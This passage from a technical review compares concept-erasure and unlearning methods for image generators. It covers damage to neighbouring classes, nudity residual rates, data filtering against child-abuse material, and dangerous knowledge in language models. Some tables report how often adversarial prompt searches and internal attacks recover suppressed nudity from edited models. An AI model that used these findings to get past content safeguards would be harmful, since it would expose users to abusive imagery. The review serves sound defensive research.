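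To find the neighbours, FADE has the original model draw every candidate concept, averages the CLIP features of each one's pictures, and picks the five concepts most similar to the target. It then trains small add-on matrices with three losses. Let $D_N$ be the average squared distance from the edited model's noise prediction for the target to the original predictions for the neighbours, and $D_f$ the same distance to the original predictions for the target. The first loss is

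$$\max(0,\;D_N-D_f+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed margin. It moves the prediction for "golf ball" away from its old value and towards the neighbours. The second loss pulls the same prediction towards a neutral concept, and the third penalises any change in the predictions for the five neighbours.

Thakral and colleagues removed nine dog breeds, flower species and bird species from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time. A classifier fine-tuned on images generated by the model scored the results, and forty people judged a sample of them. The table shows averages in percent. SPM and Concept Ablation (2023) are earlier fine-tuning methods.

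| Method | Erasure (classifier) | Neighbours (classifier) | Erasure (people) | Neighbours (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADE | 99.9 | 93.3 | 51.9 | 69.6 |
| SPM | 69.7 | 77.9 | 40.8 | 61.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 62.6 | 68.9 | 30.1 | 53.1 |
| UCE | 99.4 | 44.8 | – | – |
| ESD | 100 | 21.4 | 73.3 | 37.2 |
| Receler | 100 | 1.8 | 86.7 | about 0 |

FADE comes close to removing only what is particular to the class when a classifier judges the images. But human judges found that it removed the target only about half the time, less often than ESD did. One explanation is that FADE's first loss pushes the target towards its neighbours. If a request for a Welsh springer spaniel produces something close to an English springer, a classifier that can tell the breeds apart will count the target as removed, while most people will still see a Welsh springer. People also misidentify breeds, and without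 a human score for images from the unedited model, we can't tell how often.

The comparison with UCE is also uneven. FADE was trained on the same five neighbours used to score it, whereas UCE was given only the general words "dog", "flower" and "bird" to preserve. But FADE also protected classes outside its training set. Accuracy stayed above 75% across the hundred nearest classes, only five of which it had trained on.

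Thakral and colleagues also sorted retained classes by their CLIP similarity to the target. ESD and Forget-Me-Not, another fine-tuning method, broke down at 78% similarity, Receler at 80% and SPM beyond 90%, while FADE held up even beyond 90%. The damage FADE still does is only loosely related to similarity. When it removed the Barberton daisy, accuracy for oxeye daisies, which are 98.7% similar, fell from 99% to 95%. When it removed the blanket flower, accuracy for osteospermums, which are 89.9% similar, fell from 99.5% to 83%.

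Some of the damage from other methods looks more like a loss of what flower names mean than a loss of visual features such as petals. After ESD or Receler had removed the blanket flower, the prompt "Black-eyed Susan flower" could produce a girl with a black eye, and "Sweet William flower" could produce a man. The model no longer connected these names to flowers and instead generated images from the ordinary meanings of the words.

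All three of FADE's losses matter. For the Welsh springer spaniel, leaving out the second loss gave 100% erasure and 76% accuracy on neighbouring classes, while leaving out the first gave 28% erasure and 95% accuracy. Leaving out the third cut erasure from 99.6% to 25.4%, which is hard to explain unless the other settings needed retuning, since that loss only protects neighbours.

### Subtracting only what the neighbours lack

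Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, take the question more literally. They start from AdaVD (2025), an activation edit that subtracts the target's direction $t$ from the values in the cross-attention layers whenever a word's value vector resembles $t$ closely enough. Their method, CARE, replaces $t$ with a direction that gives less weight to anything the target shares with a few "anchor" concepts:

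$$d=\Big(\tfrac1M B^{\top}B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t,\qquad v'=v-g\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

The rows of $B$ are the value vectors of the $M$ anchors (usually six), and $g$ is AdaVD's gate. If $\gamma$ is very large, CARE is the same as AdaVD. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ becomes the part of the target that no combination of anchors can produce, and any value vector that is a combination of anchors stays unchanged.

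The earlier two-number example shows what this does. Horses are at $(0.8,\,0.6)$, and donkeys, at $(1,\,0)$, are the only anchor. With the gate fully open, these are the shares of their squared length that they keep:

| $\gamma$ | Horse | Donkey |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (AdaVD) | 0% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 95% |
| Near 0 | 64% | 100% |

In the last row, CARE has removed exactly what is particular to horses, and the remaining horse vector points in the same direction as the donkey vector but is slightly shorter. Whether that counts as erasure depends on what the later layers produce from it. If horses and donkeys had a cosine of 0.99, the horse vector would keep 98%, and the later layers might well still produce a horse.

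Erasure varies less smoothly with $\gamma$ for real faces. When Upman and colleagues used CARE to remove Bruce Lee with $\gamma$ at 0.05 or 0.10, the CLIP score for his name stayed at about 30, close to the unedited model's 30.8, so the edit had almost no effect. With $\gamma=0.20$, the score fell to 17.2, compared with 19.0 for AdaVD. CARE also changed pictures of Tom Cruise less, with an FID against the original model of 6.5 instead of AdaVD's 11.7. The additional harm AdaVD did in this case therefore produced no extra erasure.

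At first sight, the results for cartoon characters were similar. When the target was Snoopy, FID fell from 5.7 with AdaVD to 4.4 for Mickey Mouse, from 8.6 to 7.4 for SpongeBob and from 5.8 to 4.7 for Pikachu. Snoopy's CLIP score also fell, from 20.3 to 19.4.

But an appendix also lists CLIP scores for the characters that should stay, and several of these dropped. SpongeBob's fell from 27.3 in the unedited model to 22.7, about half as large a drop as Snoopy's, and Mickey's fell from 26.5 to 23.9. AdaVD left both unchanged. It is odd that CARE's pictures are closer to the originals by FID but match their names much worse by CLIP score, and odder still that SpongeBob's score was 27.2 when CARE removed Snoopy and Mickey together. Upman and colleagues treat the CLIP scores as secondary and don't discuss the drop. Until someone explains it, only FID supports the claim that CARE preserves other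 characters better.

When CARE removed Snoopy and Mickey together, it also suppressed Mickey less than AdaVD did, scoring 22.6 against 19.9. Adding SpongeBob to the targets made no difference to Mickey. Upman and colleagues regard the weaker suppression as a tradeoff for preservation when several related targets are removed at once. But they didn't test CARE on Mickey alone, so Mickey may simply be a difficult target for it.

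A more basic limit is that a user can't safely list as anchors the classes that most need protection. When the anchors were closely related to Bruce Lee, both erasure and preservation got worse, with his score rising to 22.9 and Tom Cruise's FID to 10.0. Upman and colleagues attribute the weaker erasure to the anchors absorbing part of what identifies the target.

### Drawing a box around the class

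*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) marks out the region where the forget class's activations lie. At each chosen layer, it finds the directions along which these activations vary most and takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile along each direction. These ranges form a box, and a margin on either side of it extends towards the outermost activations of any class. The method erases the class with the relabelling loss from *SalUn* and adds a penalty that limits how much the layer's output may change for activations in the margins.

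The edited layer is still linear, so it can't act as a gate that changes outputs only inside the box. Let $z$ be an activation's position along one direction, measured from the centre of the box. Changing the weight by $v$ changes the output by $vz$, which is larger in the margins than anywhere inside, so eliminating the change in the margins would also eliminate it inside. With many directions the changes can partly cancel, but Miksa and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero only if the weights along these directions don't change. Another term penalises any change in the output for the class's average activation, although one would expect the edit to change that output.

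A further theorem limits how much erasure the penalty leaves room for. For a single output of the layer,

$$\frac{(\text{largest change inside the box})^2}{\text{penalty}}\;\le\;\max_j\left(\frac{F_j}{w_j}\right)^2$$

where $F_j$ is half the width of the box along direction $j$ and $w_j$ is the width of the narrower margin beside it. A wider margin gives stronger protection outside and less room for change inside. Miksa and colleagues conclude that no choice of margins improves both, and that the strength of the penalty only sets where between the two the method operates.

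Miksa and colleagues tested this on a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, with airplanes as the forget class. BARRIER reached 95.2% unlearning accuracy and 98.6% retain accuracy, with an FID of 12.0, against 11.7 for a retrained model. Several other methods erased 99% or more, and Miksa and colleagues accept less complete erasure in order to preserve the other classes. Their table gives a retain accuracy for only three of those methods, all about 14%, which is close to chance for ten classes. SalUn is one of the three, but its FID is better than BARRIER's. Its images must therefore be good but match the wrong labels, unless the 14% figure, which comes from an earlier paper, measures something else.

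The box may contribute little. Switching off the margin penalties while keeping the rest of the method gave an unlearning accuracy of 99.0% and a retain accuracy of 99.4%, both better than with the full method, though FID worsened to 17.8. Replacing the measured margins with a single width for every direction made no difference. The protection seems to come mostly from keeping the weight change small, with little added by knowing where the airplanes lie.

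Average unlearning accuracy was 79.6% for ten ImageNet classes on Stable Diffusion. It was 100% for churches, French horns and garbage trucks, 48% for golf balls and 33% for chain saws. Miksa and colleagues suggest that the difficult classes share their main directions with other data, which makes the margins thin and limits how much the edit can change. Their theorem implies the reverse, since a thin margin makes $F_j/w_j$ larger and allows more change inside the box. Shared directions may still be why chain saws were hard to unlearn, but the theorem doesn't explain it. Neither experiment scored close neighbours separately.

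### Moving goldfish somewhere else

In *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, Choi, An and colleagues (2026) work with generators that turn noise into a picture in a single pass. Optimal transport is the problem of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty, given a penalty for each move. The unbalanced version allows the result to differ from the intended distribution but adds a penalty for the mismatch, so a generator can stop producing goldfish if the penalty for producing them is larger than the penalty for the mismatch.

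The cost depends on $d$, the distance between the features of the new picture $G_{\text{new}}(z)$ and the average features of real goldfish:

$$\text{cost}=\begin{cases}\lambda\,(m-d) & \text{if } d<m\\[2pt] \tau\,\|G_{\text{old}}(z)-G_{\text{new}}(z)\|^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Pictures within the margin $m$ of the average goldfish must move away from it, while all others must stay close to what the old generator produced from the same noise $z$. The weights $\lambda$ and $\tau$ balance these two requirements.

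Choi and colleagues removed the goldfish class on ImageNet and measured the effect on 36 other aquatic classes. Their method made goldfish 85% rarer and raised the FID of the other classes from 11.6 to 20.2. Gradient ascent raised it to 79.9. Removing goldfish therefore did some harm to related classes, but a single FID for all 36 can't show whether the harm was concentrated in other fish or spread evenly.

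In a test with ships on CIFAR-10, a margin of 0.34 worked best. At 0.30 or less, recognisable remnants of ships remained. At 0.40 or more, image quality got worse, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the margin including neighbouring classes. The method does not distinguish between a ship inside the margin and, say, an airplane with similar features. A different feature network might separate the two better, but any fixed margin would still treat everything inside it alike.

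The method also doesn't outperform SalUn on every measure. In one of the two generators, it removed more ships (90% versus 78%) but had a worse FID (21.3 versus 15.3).

### Related classes, one after another

Real requests may arrive over months, and each edit then starts from a model that earlier edits have already changed. Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion*, built DUGE for this situation. It trains the cross-attention map for the class to match

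$$A_{\text{blank}}-(A_{\text{class}}-A_{\text{blank}})$$

which reverses whatever the class name adds, much as ESD does with noise predictions. To protect everything else, it rehearses a small memory of other captions with pictures from the original model, and keeps the weights close to those from the step before.

DUGE works well for the first few removals when the classes are unrelated. After it had removed apples and broccoli, a classifier still recognised 96% of backpacks and 99% of umbrellas, almost as many as before. After four removals, umbrellas were down to 86%. Without DUGE's memory, only 2% of traffic lights were recognisable after three removals, and none of the classes was recognisable after the fourth.

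Losses seem to come sooner when the classes are related. DUGE removed basketballs, then golf balls, then tennis balls. After the second step, 14% of golf balls and 65.5% of tennis balls were still recognisable. Thakral and colleagues give no earlier figure for tennis balls, so the exact loss is unknown, but in the tests with unrelated classes, no remaining class lost as much as five points after two removals. Any damage to tennis balls didn't count against the method because they were due to be removed next, but a developer who wanted to keep them would have seen it as a failure.

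The other related sequences, such as corgi, husky and pug, appear only as sample pictures. In these samples, requests for a removed breed still produced a dog, and the breeds not yet removed looked intact. That would be the right behaviour if the aim is to remove only what is particular to a corgi, but a few pictures can't show how often it happens.

### Shared and particular patterns in a classifier

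Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MeGU*, define $P_i$ as the set of feature patterns that a classifier associates with class $i$. Classes $i$ and $j$ share the patterns in $P_i\cap P_j$, and the rest of $P_i$ distinguishes class $i$ from class $j$. The aim is to forget only these distinguishing patterns.

MeGU never lists the members of these sets. It asks a separate model that handles both pictures and text how similar the classes are, and uses the answers to give each forget picture a new label, one that is fairly similar without being the closest. It then prepares two patterns of noise to add to the picture. One makes the frozen classifier more confident of the new label, and the other pushes it away from the old one:

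$$N=0.7\,N_{\text{new}}+0.3\,N_{\text{old}}$$

Finally, the classifier trains on the noisy pictures with their new labels, together with ordinary retained pictures. The second noise acts against everything the classifier uses to recognise the old class, including patterns shared with other classes. The first noise is supposed to restore whatever the old class has in common with the new one. Removing only what is particular to the old class therefore depends on the two noises cancelling on the shared patterns, and the method does not check that they do.

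One of the experiments tested this with a classifier that sorted pictures into twenty broad categories, one of them natural scenes. The classifier had to forget pictures of the sea while keeping the other scenes. A model retrained without sea pictures still put 74% to 77% of them in the natural scenes category, evidently because the sea has much in common with other landscapes. An edit that removed only what is particular to the sea should leave accuracy on sea pictures near that range.

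| Network | Original | Retrained | MeGU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.7% | 77.3% | 84.4% |
| Vision transformer | 98.4% | 74.2% | 12.8% |

In one network, MeGU left more ability to recognize the forgotten class than retraining did. In the other, it also removed most of the recognition that features shared with other scenes would have allowed. Overall accuracy on the retained pictures hardly changed in either network, so we can't use it to tell whether MeGU correctly separated the features particular to the class from the shared ones.

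*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* addresses a similar problem in classifiers. It includes a test in which the model should forget the aquarium fish class but retain four other classes of fish, where damage is most likely.

For either method to do the same in a generator, the features particular to the class would need to exist somewhere that an edit can reach without touching shared features such as fins and scales. A classifier can forget aquarium fish with every feature left in place, as Gao and colleagues showed by editing only the last layer, but a generator has to change what it draws. MeGU's noises would also need a substitute, because they depend on class scores that a diffusion model doesn't compute. The nearest equivalent is the difference between the model's noise predictions under two labels.

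Aquarium fish, like horses, may have no feature of their own, only a particular arrangement of fins, scales, bright orange and glass tanks. The hardest condition is that the edit must stop the model from generating that arrangement, whatever the prompt, while still letting it generate each feature in other arrangements.

### A better point or a way out?

FADE has the strongest evidence of escaping the trade-off. Its classifier scores pass both thresholds, 90 for erasure and 80 for neighbours, that none of the thirteen methods in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* met on average. That paper's lower bound doesn't rule this out, since its proof has gaps. But FADE was tested on different targets and neighbours, the neighbours were also used in its training, and human judges scored it well below both thresholds. Adversarial prompts still produced the removed dog breeds 21% of the time. For closely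 related classes, FADE probably achieves a much better trade-off than ESD or UCE, but the classifier scores overstate how good it is.

The other methods each have a setting that trades one goal against the other: $\gamma$ in CARE, the strength of the penalty in BARRIER and the margin in Choi and colleagues' method. Such a setting doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, since CARE did better than AdaVD on both goals for Bruce Lee. But once a method can no longer improve on both goals at once, changing its setting can only improve one by worsening the other.

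A method could avoid the curve only by changing the conditions that produce it. A gate such as SCOPE's does this to the extent that it can distinguish a horse from a donkey. Another method could train the model to keep classes separate from the start. None of the methods in this section does either completely. CARE uses AdaVD's gate, but that gate responds to resemblance to the target, so it also responds to closely related classes.

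### When forgetting should spread

All of this assumes that unlearning should preserve neighbouring classes. But according to a 2026 paper on an energy-based method, forgetting should sometimes spread to near classes, such as lookalike faces.

They have a point. Suppose a woman asks for a model to stop producing her face. If the edit removes only what distinguishes her from the people most like her, the model will still draw someone her friends could mistake for her. That would be close to useless to her, though it would be an excellent result by FADE's definition, because the lookalikes are intact and a precise classifier no longer detects her. Similarly, the owner of a cartoon character may object to near copies as much as to exact ones.

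If an edit to remove one woman's face spreads too far, the model also gets worse at drawing other people of her age or ethnicity, who didn't ask for the edit. A fair limit on the spread would depend on which faces people confuse, which a classifier's labels don't measure. FADE's forty judges come closer to measuring this kind of confusion, at least for dogs and flowers. In Choi and colleagues' method, the margin $m$ already sets how far forgetting spreads, and a value that is too wide for ships might be about right for a face.

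## How completely do these edits remove harmful output?

Developers mostly want to block explicit pictures, violent pictures and dangerous instructions. Shared features cause even more trouble with these outputs. An explicit picture contains a person, skin, a pose and a room, all of which the model must still draw for permitted requests. A violent picture may contain a kitchen knife, which the model must also draw to illustrate a recipe.

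Wang and colleagues measured how much neighbouring classes degrade when a model unlearns one class, but they tested only animals and everyday objects. Their results therefore give no estimate of the trade-off for harmful content.

### Harm made of permitted parts

Some harmful content combines elements that are acceptable on their own. Child sexual abuse material is a grave example. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) splits its US legal definition into two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. Image models can combine concepts that appear only separately in their training data, so a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and explicit pictures of adults might produce this material even if its training data contained none. Creţu and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep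 at least one of the two concepts out of the training data.

Such a combination may have no class-specific features. If the model represents it as the sum of its parts, a linear edit that spares both parts also spares the combination, just as no linear edit could remove horses and spare both donkeys and saddles. A gate could avoid this by acting only when it detects both parts together. Kim and colleagues' method, SAEParate, did something similar for harmless combinations such as dogs in a cartoon style, but an object and a drawing style are probably easier to tell apart inside the network than two properties of the same person.

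### How often the unedited model produces harmful pictures

Most tests use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 human-written prompts, many of which are not openly explicit. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4 to generate 8,015 pictures from I2P and three smaller prompt sets. Three experts labelled each picture by majority vote. The table shows the percentage of pictures with each kind of content.

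| Prompt set | Nudity | Violence | Horror | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 15.5 | 10.1 | 20.7 | 41.0 |
| 4chan | 15.0 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 23.1 |
| Lexica | 13.8 | 10.1 | 39.0 | 54.4 |
| Template | 27.3 | 33.2 | 34.3 | 75.8 |

The prompts from 4chan, an online forum, had the most offensive wording but produced the fewest harmful pictures, because many expressed opinions without describing anything to draw. Mildly worded prompts often produced harmful pictures. A filter that looks for offensive words would therefore block many harmless requests and miss many harmful ones.

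These base rates affect how an edit's results should be interpreted. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that Concept Ablation, an earlier fine-tuning method, left exposed body parts in 9.27% of I2P pictures. People found nudity in only 15.5% of the unedited model's pictures. The comparison is rough because a detector produced the first figure, but it suggests that much of the nudity remained.

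### Nudity under ordinary requests

Liu and colleagues compared their activation edit, SafeRedir, with eleven earlier methods. One test used prompts that asked openly for nudity, and another used prompts from I2P. The first two columns below show the percentage of pictures in which detectors still found nudity. The last column shows how often a detector found a person when the prompt involved one. For the unedited model, that figure was 96.6%.

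| Method | Open requests | I2P | People still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRedir | 0.2 | 0.7 | 95.6 |
| MACE | 0.7 | 4.0 | 90.2 |
| Receler | 0.8 | 6.8 | 61.0 |
| RECE | 1.0 | 6.8 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.0 | 1.9 | 77.3 |
| ESD | 7.2 | 11.5 | 79.0 |
| UCE | 7.3 | 8.9 | 83.4 |
| ConceptPrune | 10.3 | 71.8 | 81.8 |

ConceptPrune switches off neurons associated with the concept. Of the four methods missing from the table, one left nudity in 5% of pictures for open requests, and the other three left it in 26% to 51%. The unedited Stable Diffusion v1.5, which is closely related to the model tested, produced nudity for about 79% of open requests.

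The I2P column probably covers only a subset of the 4,703 prompts, because every percentage in it corresponds to a whole number out of 426. Liu and colleagues presumably chose prompts that tend to produce nudity, which would explain how ConceptPrune could reach 72% when the unedited model's rate on the whole set is 15.5%.

A small residual rate still matters when someone can keep asking. If each picture independently shows the content with probability $r$, the chance of getting it at least once in $n$ pictures is

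$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Creţu and colleagues measure protection by the number of pictures, $n$, that someone must generate to have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful one. At Liu and colleagues' rates for open requests, $n$ is about 40 after an ESD edit, 400 after Receler and 1,900 after SafeRedir. These estimates assume that failures are independent, which is unlikely because some prompts fail much more often than others. Someone who finds one of those prompts needs far fewer attempts.

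The last column of the table measures damage to a shared feature, the person. Receler suppressed nudity almost completely, but more than a third of the people disappeared as well. Their absence doesn't explain the suppression, because even if every remaining nude picture came from the 61% that still showed a person, only about 1.2% of those would contain nudity. Receler can evidently produce people without nudity, so it removes many of them unnecessarily. MACE suppressed nudity equally well and kept far more people.

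SafeRedir's advantage is consistent with how gates performed on object classes. Its classifier acts if it detects unsafe content at any denoising step, and it did so 99.6% of the time on a set of adversarial prompts. But that set contains only unsafe prompts, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. Because one detection among dozens of steps is enough to trigger it, the classifier could interrupt a fair number of harmless pictures, which Liu and colleagues list as a risk.

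### Counting armpits

Miksa et al. and Deng et al. ran I2P prompts through edited models and counted exposed body parts with a detector called NudeNet. Each exposed part counts separately, so one picture can add several detections. Before editing, Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced 743 detections, SDXL 694 and FLUX 605. The table shows the percentage that remained after each edit.

| Method | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | SDXL | FLUX |
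|---|---|---|---|
| BARRIER | 2 | – | 28 |
| AVCE | – | 11 | – |
| RECE | 9 | 35 | – |
| MACE | 15 | 71 | 42 |
| ESD | 17 or 42 | 46 | 84 |
| UCE | 24 | 51 | 29 |

ESD has two figures for v1.4 because Miksa and colleagues tested two versions. They also list 838 detections for Concept Ablation, more than before the edit. GLoCE, a 2025 method with a gate, had the lowest count on v1.4, at 8, or 1%. SAeUron, which turns down sparse autoencoder features, left 18, and BARRIER left 17.

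Suppression is much weaker on the newer models. MACE removed 85% of the detections on v1.4 but only 29% on SDXL. Most of these methods were developed on the first generation of Stable Diffusion, and other settings might work better on SDXL. Xiahou and colleagues also found that older methods lose much of their effect on SDXL-Turbo, which they suspect is partly due to its small number of denoising steps. On FLUX, UCE reduced the score for how well pictures match their captions from 30.9 to 24.6, so some of the nudity probably disappeared because the model no longer drew what people asked for. BARRIER kept that score at 30.8, although its FID worsened from 21.3 to 31.1.

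NudeNet's categories include armpits, bellies and feet, which are not explicit. On SDXL, these three account for 428 of the 694 detections. An edit can therefore improve its total by hiding features that ordinary pictures of people share. Chen and colleagues propose a score that would reveal this, the percentage reduction in genital detections minus the reduction for other body parts. The unedited SDXL produced only 15 genital detections, too few for a reliable comparison, but Deng and colleagues' counts allow a broader one:

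| Method | Breasts, buttocks and genitals: reduction | Armpits, bellies and feet: reduction |
|---|---|---|
| AVCE | 89% | 89% |
| AdvUnlearn | 73% | 62% |
| RECE | 71% | 61% |
| STEREO | 68% | 58% |
| ESD | 63% | 49% |
| UCE | 53% | 47% |
| MACE | 34% | 26% |

AVCE suppressed the most and removed the harmless parts as thoroughly as the explicit ones. The other methods were somewhat more selective. BARRIER shows a similar pattern on v1.4, removing 99% of the detections common to both sexes and 96% of the others.

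This doesn't prove that the edits damaged the models' ability to draw feet. Clothes cover armpits and bellies as well as feet, so a model that dresses everyone would produce the same results even if that ability were undamaged. One could settle this by asking an edited model for swimmers or barefoot dancers and checking whether it still draws them correctly.

### One method, many residual rates

Tran and Woo report much higher residual rates. They generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4 from only ten I2P prompts and ran a nudity detector on them. Nudity still appeared in 41.3% of the pictures after an ESD edit and in 50.0% after SalUn. Adding random noise to the weights during training lowered ESD's rate to 22.4%, and adding both noise and gradient ascent lowered SalUn's rate to 25.0%.

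ESD's residual rate is 41.3% in Tran and Woo's test, 11.5% and 7.2% in Liu and colleagues' tests, and 3.2% in another test by Miksa and colleagues. Edit strength does not obviously explain the difference. Tran and Woo's basic version makes the unwanted prompt act like a blank one, but a version that steers away from the concept, as ESD normally does, still had a rate of 41.5%. The choice of prompts probably matters more. Tran and Woo generated a hundred pictures from each of ten prompts, which provides little evidence about other prompts, and they give no rate for the unedited model.

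Detectors add to the uncertainty. Xiahou and colleagues show images that a classifier scored similarly, although people would see the concept clearly in some and barely in others. A percentage for "nudity removed" therefore means little unless readers also know the base model, the prompts and the detector.

The percentages also don't measure violence. Liu, Miksa, Deng, Tran and their colleagues all scored the remaining nudity, even though I2P includes violent prompts. Chen and colleagues' human labels show how often an unedited model generates violence, but an edit may not suppress violence as well as it suppresses nudity. A detector can look for exposed body parts, whereas violence often depends on what people in the picture are doing to each other.

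### When someone is trying to get around the edit

Adversarial tests instead measure whether a determined person can recover the content. The table shows the percentage of attempts that recovered nudity. The first column uses a fixed list of prompts designed to evade safeguards. The next three come from three research groups that ran the same automatic search for effective prompts. The last uses an attack that works on the model's internal representation of words and needs access to the model itself.

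| Method | Fixed list, v1.4 (Liu) | Search, v1.4 (Liu) | Search, v1.4 (Miksa) | Search, SDXL (Deng) | Internal attack, v1.4 (Miksa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 1.0 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72.4 | 66.3 |
| STEREO | – | – | 4.2 | 70.2 | 4.2 |
| SafeRedir | 1.7 | 9.4 | – | – | – |
| AVCE | – | – | – | 13.5 | – |
| BARRIER | – | – | 37.9 | – | 13.7 |
| RECE | 29.0 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 76.1 | 46.3 |
| MACE | 2.4 | 62.5 | 41.9 | 79.3 | 66.3 |
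| ESD | 5.9 | 56.3 | 43.2 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| UCE | 38.7 | 82.8 | 70.5 | 84.7 | 70.5 |

A low rate of harmful output under ordinary requests evidently doesn't predict resistance to a search. MACE suppressed nudity without removing it: nudity appeared in fewer than 1 in 100 pictures for open requests, but the search recovered it in 42% to 63% of attempts. AdvUnlearn and STEREO did far better against the search on v1.4, as expected of methods trained to resist such attacks. However, AdvUnlearn didn't protect against the internal attack, and neither method protected SDXL well.

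On v1.4, only STEREO resisted both the search and the internal attack almost completely. It also did the most damage to neighbouring classes in Wang and colleagues' tests, though those tests don't show how much damage it does when the target is nudity. Its general scores look normal in Miksa and colleagues' comparison, but many edits that damaged close neighbours also had acceptable general scores.

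Liu and colleagues also tested SafeRedir with a search adapted to its detector. This search recovered nudity in at most 7.8% of attempts, compared with 9.4% for the ordinary search. An attacker who knows more about the defence should do at least as well as one who knows less, so the adapted search was probably not very effective, and its result is weak evidence of what a better one could achieve.

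Deng and colleagues audited edited models by having them complete a noisy picture of the concept without a prompt. AVCE received a confidence score of 0.21 for nudity, while the earlier methods scored between 0.65 and 0.87. AVCE also suppressed more than the other methods on ordinary and adversarial prompts. All three kinds of test were run on SDXL, and none measures how much AVCE also removed from permitted pictures of people.

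### Leaving the data out

A developer can also filter the training data before the model learns anything harmful. If the filter works, the result is close to a retrained reference. In the strictest example, OpenAI's researchers removed every picture of a person from the training data of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model. According to Creţu and colleagues, the model then failed to draw people whether the request was harmful or innocent, so the filtering prevented harmful images by removing the entire neighbouring class.

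Stable Diffusion 2.x was trained on data that excluded only pictures a classifier rated as very likely to be explicit. Later studies found that these models still generated explicit content.

Creţu and colleagues tested a filter that removes pictures of children from the training data and keeps pictures of adults. For ethical and legal reasons, they measured its effect with a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the pictures. The best of more than twenty detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children. If 5% of a billion training pictures show children, the 6% it missed would be three million pictures.

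They then trained image networks from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two data sets. Filtering made the proxy rarer, but it still appeared within 12 attempts with 95% probability. The people in these pictures looked about seven years older than those from the unfiltered models. This fits the idea that a retrained model replaces a missing class with the most similar remaining ones, here older teenagers and young adults. The pictures that the filter missed must also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The networks also relied on an existing text encoder, which had learned the relevant words from unfiltered data.

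Creţu and colleagues tested what a perfect filter would achieve by using a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion v1.4 was finished. The model could not draw the character from its name or from any of twenty descriptions. After further training on pictures of the character, the model could draw it, and could also show it wearing glasses, a combination absent from the original training data. Even complete removal therefore only delays harmful output from a model that people can download and retrain. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters give limited protection when a company keeps the weights private and none when it releases them.

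The test with the cartoon character may make filtering look more effective than it would be for children. No other class looks much like the character, whereas children share nearly all their features with adults. Even after perfect filtering, a model might therefore approximate children better than it could approximate the character.

Filtering also harmed related concepts. The filtered models had more trouble drawing playgrounds and were less likely to produce young women when asked for "woman" or "mother". They lost these shared features without any editing, because filtering had removed many of the training pictures that contained them. The same can happen in any retrained reference model.

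### What developers say they rely on

The measures that Chen and colleagues attribute to developers work on the training data or the finished image, so none of them is an unlearning edit to a trained model. Stable Diffusion v1.4 came with a checker that blacks out explicit images, and Stable Diffusion v2.1 was trained on filtered data. OpenAI says it filtered the training data for DALL·E 3, its 2023 image model, and it also trained separate classifiers for content such as pornography and violence.

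Creţu and colleagues report that OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow child-safety recommendations from two non-profit organisations, Thorn and All Tech Is Human. One recommendation is to remove pictures of children from data sets that contain adult sexual content. The pledges are not evidence of which data the companies' current models were trained on.

Unlearning could still be useful as one safeguard among several. If an edited model produces explicit content in 7% of pictures and an output checker misses a tenth of those, 0.7% of all pictures would be explicit and go undetected. The real figure would probably be higher, because both safeguards may well miss the same pictures, such as nudes in an unusual artistic style. Liu and colleagues found that adding SafeRedir to models already edited by other methods lowered the success rate of the prompt search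 by an average of 44 percentage points.

### Dangerous knowledge in language models

In language models, the harmful class is often a body of knowledge, and its overlap with permitted knowledge is even harder to avoid. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez et al., 2025) discusses fields such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where the same facts can be used for protection or attack. A model may also combine individually harmless facts into something dangerous. Unlearning those facts would also take them away from doctors and security engineers, but if only the dangerous conclusion were unlearned, the model could work it out again.

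Shilov and colleagues (2025) developed selective gradient masking, the technique that Wybitul and colleagues used to keep biology in a small group of weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, they delete that group after training, as an alternative to data filtering and ordinary unlearning edits. In a model trained on Wikipedia with some articles mislabelled, deletion gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other subjects than data filtering did. A likely reason is that the model also stores much of what it learns from unlabelled biology articles in the biology weights. Relearning biology after deletion took seven times as many training steps as it did after representation misdirection, an ordinary edit.

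That result is more durable than those of most edits, but the target was all of biology. Making a model help with vaccines but not with pathogens would require separating two kinds of biological knowledge that share most of their facts and methods. Labelling articles by subject doesn't separate them, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary biology a model would lose along with the dangerous part.
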